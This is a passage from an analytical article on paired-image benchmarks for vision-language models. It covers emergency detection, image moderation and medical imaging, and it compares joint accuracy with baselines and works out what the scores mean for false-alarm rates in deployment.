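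These probabilities also appear not to be the ones behind the models' answers. InternVL3-8B's best F1 score over all cut-offs is 0.70, yet its ordinary answers score 0.76. The best cut-off should do at least as well as the one the model already uses. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's probabilities separate emergencies from safe scenes no better than chance, although the model called 90% of emergencies dangerous and only 48% of safe scenes. The models wrote out a reason with each answer, and a probability taken at a different point in the reply could differ a lot from the final choice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a better cut-off would help.

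### The real-world pairs

The generated images might contain oddities that make safe scenes look dangerous. To check for this, Choi and colleagues ran the test on their 25 pairs of real photographs and again found high recall and many false alarms.

That makes it unlikely that the over-warning is caused entirely by image generation, but 25 pairs are too few to measure the difference between photographs and generated images. A false alarm rate of about 50% on 25 safe photographs has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way. If generated images raised the rate from 40% to 54%, this check would probably not detect it.

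### Image moderation

The models that Helbling and colleagues tested on the 1,510 SafetyPairs showed the opposite tendency. Each model receives the content policy along with one image and decides whether the image is safe. The eight models range from LLaVA-1.5 (2023) to InternVL3 and Gemma 3 (2025), and five of them were also included in the emergency test.

The paper gives each model's accuracy over both sides, *m*, and its recall on the unsafe images, *a*. The two sides have equal numbers of images, so the accuracy on the other side is *b* = 2*m* − *a*. The paper's precision figures are consistent with these values to within rounding.

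| Model | *a* (unsafe images) | *b* (safe images) | *m*² | *ab* | Possible range of *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.2% | 81.8% | 53.3% | 52.5% | 46.0–64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.7% | 78.1% | 48.9% | 48.2% | 39.8–61.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.0% | 87.0% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 34.0–47.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.6% | 90.6% | 45.0% | 39.5% | 34.2–43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | 87.0% | 39.8% | 34.1% | 26.2–39.2% |
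| InternVL3-8B | 37.1% | 91.5% | 41.3% | 33.9% | 28.6–37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.0% | 89.4% | 39.9% | 33.1% | 26.4–37.0% |
| InternVL3-14B | 20.9% | 94.9% | 33.5% | 19.8% | 15.8–20.9% |

Joint accuracy must be below *m*² for the bottom five models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, recognised only 37.0% of the unsafe images, so its joint accuracy can't reach the squared baseline of 39.9%. In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model missed more unsafe images than the smaller one.

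Helbling and colleagues also compared the kinds of errors made on pairs. By far the most common was calling both images safe, followed by calling both unsafe. The rarest was swapping the answers, which means calling the original safe and the edited image unsafe. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to the two images were independent, swaps would instead be more common than calling both unsafe. The model called 10.6% of the edited images unsafe, and with independent answers it would have called the original unsafe in only 37% of those pairs and safe in the other 63%.

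If the order holds for each model, all six models that recognised fewer than half of the unsafe images must have negative covariance. Joint accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be below 31.7%, and so also below the product baseline of 33.1%. The model's general preference for "safe" would still account for most of the shortfall, but its answers would also depend partly on the scene the two images share. When it calls an edited image unsafe, it has usually called the original unsafe too.

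### Are these pairs harder than ordinary images?

The same eight models also judged a balanced sample from LlavaGuard, the source of the unsafe images. Helbling and colleagues report that the models were about 5 points less accurate on SafetyPairs than on this sample, though the average drop in their table is 3.3 points, and LLaVA-1.5 dropped only 0.2 points.

Surprisingly, the loss in accuracy came from the unedited unsafe images. On average, the models recognised 43.8% of the unsafe images in SafetyPairs, compared with 51.6% in LlavaGuard. They did slightly better on SafetyPairs' edited safe images (87.5%) than on LlavaGuard's ordinary safe ones (86.3%), so the edited images were no harder to recognise as safe.

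The choice of originals is the likely reason. An image enters the set only if a small edit can make it acceptable, so its violation is usually a single object or gesture. Images full of violence are easy to recognise, but they would tend to be left out because they are hard to fix with a small edit.

### The leaning depends on the task

Half the images in each test are harmful, but GPT-4o called 76% of the VERI images dangerous and only 26% of the SafetyPairs images unsafe. InternVL3-14B's rates were 73% and 13%. A model's level of caution therefore varies with the test, so a rate measured on one may not hold on another. The tests differ in both their images and their questions, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

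Other tests also differ in which way models err. Zhou found a strong leaning towards "hazard" at construction sites, while two of the three models that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tested on images combined with requests mostly erred towards "safe". In *VSCBench*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 3,600 combinations of image and text that look or read alike but differ in safety. The models erred in both directions, answering some harmful requests and refusing some harmless ones. Some of the four remedies the researchers tried reduced these errors but made the models less useful in general.

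A developer who corrects over-warning in one product could therefore cause more missed hazards in another. The correction has to use the question and the kind of images that the product will receive.

### Radiology

Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2025) report enough in *MediConfusion* to reconstruct the outcomes for whole pairs. The test has 176 pairs of medical images, with one two-option question for each pair. As in MMVP, they looked for images that an encoder represents alike. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images, and at most 0.75 in DINOv2.

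GPT-4 wrote the questions from the image captions, and a radiologist scored and corrected them. The images in a pair often look quite different to a doctor, so the test shows whether models confuse images that their encoders might confuse, not images that people find hard to tell apart. The paper doesn't report how well a radiologist does on the finished test.

Of the 13 models, 12 scored below the 25% expected from guessing on pairs. The exception is Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 29.5%, although the abstract says all the models were below chance. It got 52 pairs right, compared with the 44 expected from guessing, a difference that could easily be luck. The table shows seven of the models, all from early 2025 or before. "Same answer" is the paper's confusion measure, the share of pairs in which the model chose the same option twice, excluding pairs with an unusable answer.

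| Model | Single-image accuracy | *J* | *m*² | Same answer | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.9% | 29.5% | 38.4% | 67.0% | 52 | 114 | 10 |
| o1 | 58.0% | 21.6% | 33.6% | 73.0% | 38 | 128 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.1% | 19.9% | 26.1% | 58.5% | 35 | 110 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 18.8% | 31.6% | 75.0% | 33 | 132 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 54.3% | 16.5% | 29.4% | 75.6% | 29 | 133 | 14 |
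| Claude 3 Opus | 50.9% | 8.5% | 25.9% | 84.1% | 15 | 149 | 12 |
| LLaVA-Med | 49.7% | 0% | 24.7% | 99.4% | 0 | 175 | 1 |

The published figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash are slightly inconsistent. Its same-answer rate implies that it got only one answer right in 118 pairs, while its accuracies imply 114.

Every model in the table falls short of its squared baseline. The shortfall is 12.9 points for GPT-4o (95% interval 10 to 16) and 8.8 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash (interval 6 to 12). LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, has a shortfall of 24.7 points, close to the largest possible. It chose the same option for both images in 175 of the 176 pairs.

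As with MMVP, only the squared baseline applies, because the sides have no fixed meaning. A model that prefers option A would also repeat its answers. Separate accuracies for the questions where A is right and those where B is right would show such a preference, but Sepehri and colleagues don't report them.

### A score below chance can still involve vision

GPT-4o used the images, even though its score of 18.8% is below the 25% expected from coin flips. A model that ignores the images and picks option A with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and it swaps the two answers with the same probability. For any *p*, it should therefore get both right about as often as both wrong. GPT-4o got both right in 33 pairs and both wrong in 11, a split that would happen by chance only about once in 800 tests.

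For Claude 3 Opus, the split is 15 to 12, which gives no evidence that the images helped. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it is 35 to 31, so when the model changed its answer, it was hardly more likely to be right than wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro repeated its answer less often than any other model in the table, but a low same-answer rate is a good sign only if most of the changes go in the right direction. Sepehri and colleagues suggest that the Gemini models may detect the difference between the images but lack the medical knowledge to interpret it. That is possible, but random variation would produce the same split.

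Medical training didn't help. All three medical models scored below 6% on pairs, even though their training data included the images and captions that the test draws on. Errors were common in telling normal anatomy from disease, recognising bright regions in MRI scans, and detecting stents (small tubes that hold a blood vessel open).

### A later result on the same pairs

*DoubleTake* (Patel and Patel, 2026) raised the best joint accuracy on MediConfusion to 43.75%. The system finds three reference images for each question, has a model compare the test image with each of them, and combines the answers, giving more weight to the confident ones. If the two images in a pair still get the same answer, or if either answer is uncertain, the model sees both images together and can revise its answers.

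| | Single-image accuracy | *m*² | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 61.9% | 38.4% | 29.5% |
| With references, no joint step | 59.9% | 35.9% | 27.8% |
| Full system | 64.2% | 41.2% | 43.75% |

The whole gain comes from the last step, which brings joint accuracy to 2.5 points above the squared baseline. Without that step, the system does slightly worse than the model alone and is about 8 points below the baseline.

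Patel and Patel acknowledge that a hospital can't use that step on a new patient's scan, because the scan doesn't come with a partner that needs a different answer. The 43.75% may also be a little high, because they tried different settings on the test itself and kept the ones that scored best. Most other settings gave 37% to 42%. They call the model Gemini 2.0 Pro, but the scores for the model alone are identical to those Sepehri and colleagues published for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

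### Complete failure on one diagnosis

Averages can hide a problem even when a test reports *a* and *b*. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested five open models on 6,048 questions about chest X-rays. Half of the images show the condition in question, though the images are not in matched pairs.

For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B answered "no" every time, so they missed all 432 cases. MedGemma-4B found 38% of the cases, and Lingshu-7B found 67%. A probe could still detect the condition in the first two models' internal vectors, so the information was present, but their answers didn't reflect it.

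On matched pairs of X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, both models would have *a* = 0%, *b* = 100% and a joint accuracy of zero. If the test also included questions about other conditions, the average accuracy could be acceptable and the failure could go unnoticed.

### Medical photographs and the leading models of 2026

Most of the models described so far are at least a year old. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three much newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, on 40 pairs of generated photographs. In each pair, one photograph shows a sign of disease and the other shows a harmless or unrelated look-alike on the same person, such as chickenpox and pimples, or blue fingernails and purple nail polish.

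Each model described each photograph twice, first alone and then next to a real chest X-ray that fitted the disease. Both photographs in a pair came with the same X-ray. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared the descriptions with what the photographs showed. In the table, a disease photograph counts as right if the model didn't miss the sign of disease, and a look-alike counts as right if the model didn't invent one.

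| Model | Disease sign, photo alone | Disease sign, with X-ray | Look-alike, photo alone | Look-alike, with X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0% | 97.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 92.5% | 97.5% | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.5% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 55.0% |

The X-ray acts like a scene tendency that the researchers can add or remove. The same X-ray accompanies both photographs and suggests disease, so it helps the model answer correctly on one but misleads it on the other. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine birthmark when it saw only the photograph, but called the same mark bruising when it also saw an X-ray that suggested an injury.

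Banerjee and colleagues don't report joint accuracy, but its possible range is narrow for two of the models. With the X-ray, GPT-6 Astra got at most 42.5% of pairs right, below its squared baseline of 49.0%, and Gemini 4 Argon got at most 55.0%, below its baseline of 58.1%. With the photographs alone, either model could have met its baseline or fallen short of it.

The prompt asked for a description of what was visible in the photograph, separately from what it might mean, so the X-ray should not have influenced the description, although a doctor making a diagnosis could reasonably let it influence how they read an unclear mark on the skin. Several descriptions contain details that aren't in the photograph. One describes nail polish as thick, curved, discoloured nails. A doctor who reads that description would take it as independent support for the diagnosis, when it partly comes from the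 X-ray.

With only 40 pairs, the figures are imprecise. GPT-6 Astra's 57.5% rate of invented signs has an interval of 41% to 73%. The increase caused by the X-ray was significant for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (*p* = 0.02 each) but not for Gemini 4 Argon (*p* = 0.22). The paper also gives *p* < 0.001 for the three models together, but that calculation counts each of the 40 photographs three times. The results show that leading models in late 2026 still often made this kind of error. Nobody has run the older models on these pairs, so it isn't known how much models have improved since GPT-4o.

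### From test scores to errors in use

A camera system that watches for emergencies sees one image at a time. The number of errors it makes depends on *a*, *b* and how common emergencies are. Joint accuracy doesn't enter the calculation. If a share *π* of the images shows an emergency, then:

share of alarms that are real = *aπ* / (*aπ* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *π*))

Half of the images in VERI show emergencies (*π* = 1/2), and 64.5% of GPT-4o's alarms are correct. If one image in 1,000 showed an emergency, and *a* and *b* stayed the same, then out of 100,000 images GPT-4o would flag 98 of the 100 emergencies and about 54,000 safe scenes. Only one alarm in 550 would be correct.

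Unlike recall, joint accuracy measures whether a model's right answers depend on the detail that matters. GPT-4o's recall is 98%, but its joint accuracy is at most 46%, so in at least 52 of the 98 pairs where it recognised the emergency, it also called the safe scene dangerous. More than half of its correct warnings are therefore no evidence that it noticed what made the scene an emergency. Those warnings could disappear if a new building or camera changes the general look of the scenes.

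Joint accuracy also affects how errors are distributed among cameras when each camera watches one place. If 100 cameras each see their scene first in a safe state and then in an emergency, InternVL3-8B (*a* = 80%, *b* = 69%) makes 31 false alarms and misses 20 emergencies, whatever its joint accuracy is.

| | *J* = 55% | *J* = 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 55 cameras | 49 cameras |
| Alarm both times | 25 | 31 |
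| Silent both times | 14 | 20 |
| Alarm only when safe | 6 | 0 |

At the lower joint accuracy, more cameras give the same answer whatever happens. Staff will probably learn to ignore a camera that always raises the alarm, and they have no reason to suspect a fault in one that never does. The numbers are only an illustration, because VERI's pairs are not before-and-after images of one place. The construction-site pairs are closer to that.

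### Do hard pairs exaggerate the risk?

The main objection to all these tests is that researchers chose the pairs to be difficult. *MediConfusion* goes further and selects images that a medical encoder confuses. Cameras mostly record empty corridors and people walking past, and rarely CPR classes. A false alarm rate of 54% on images chosen to be difficult is therefore almost no guide to the rate on an ordinary day, and the figure of one real alarm in 550 is far too pessimistic.

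The counterargument is that false alarms and missed hazards come mostly from look-alikes such as these. In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul responded to reports of apartment fires that turned out to be fireplace videos on televisions. People had made the reports, so look-alikes also occur outside test sets and fool humans. Choi and colleagues estimate that a false alarm costs roughly $1,000 to $2,500.

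How far this reply holds depends on how common look-alikes are. Keep the 100,000 images with 100 emergencies, and suppose the model raises a false alarm on 54% of look-alikes but on only 0.1% of other safe scenes. (The 0.1% is invented.)

| Look-alikes among safe scenes | False alarms from look-alikes | False alarms from other scenes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 539 | 99 | 13% |
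| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 100 | 48% |

In the first case, look-alikes cause about 85% of the false alarms, so a paired test measures the main problem. In the second case, they cause few of the false alarms, and an operator would gain more from reducing errors on ordinary scenes. At these rates, look-alikes cause most of the false alarms once they make up more than about one in 540 safe scenes.

VERI, SafetyPairs and MediConfusion don't measure how common look-alikes are, and their frequency will differ between a gym, a kitchen and a building site. An operator can estimate that frequency by running the model silently for a few weeks on the cameras it will use. Checking every alarm and a random sample of the images that raised none gives the false alarm rate and shows how many false alarms come from look-alikes. Missed emergencies are harder to count this way because emergencies are rare, so the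 operator still needs a test set that contains enough of them.
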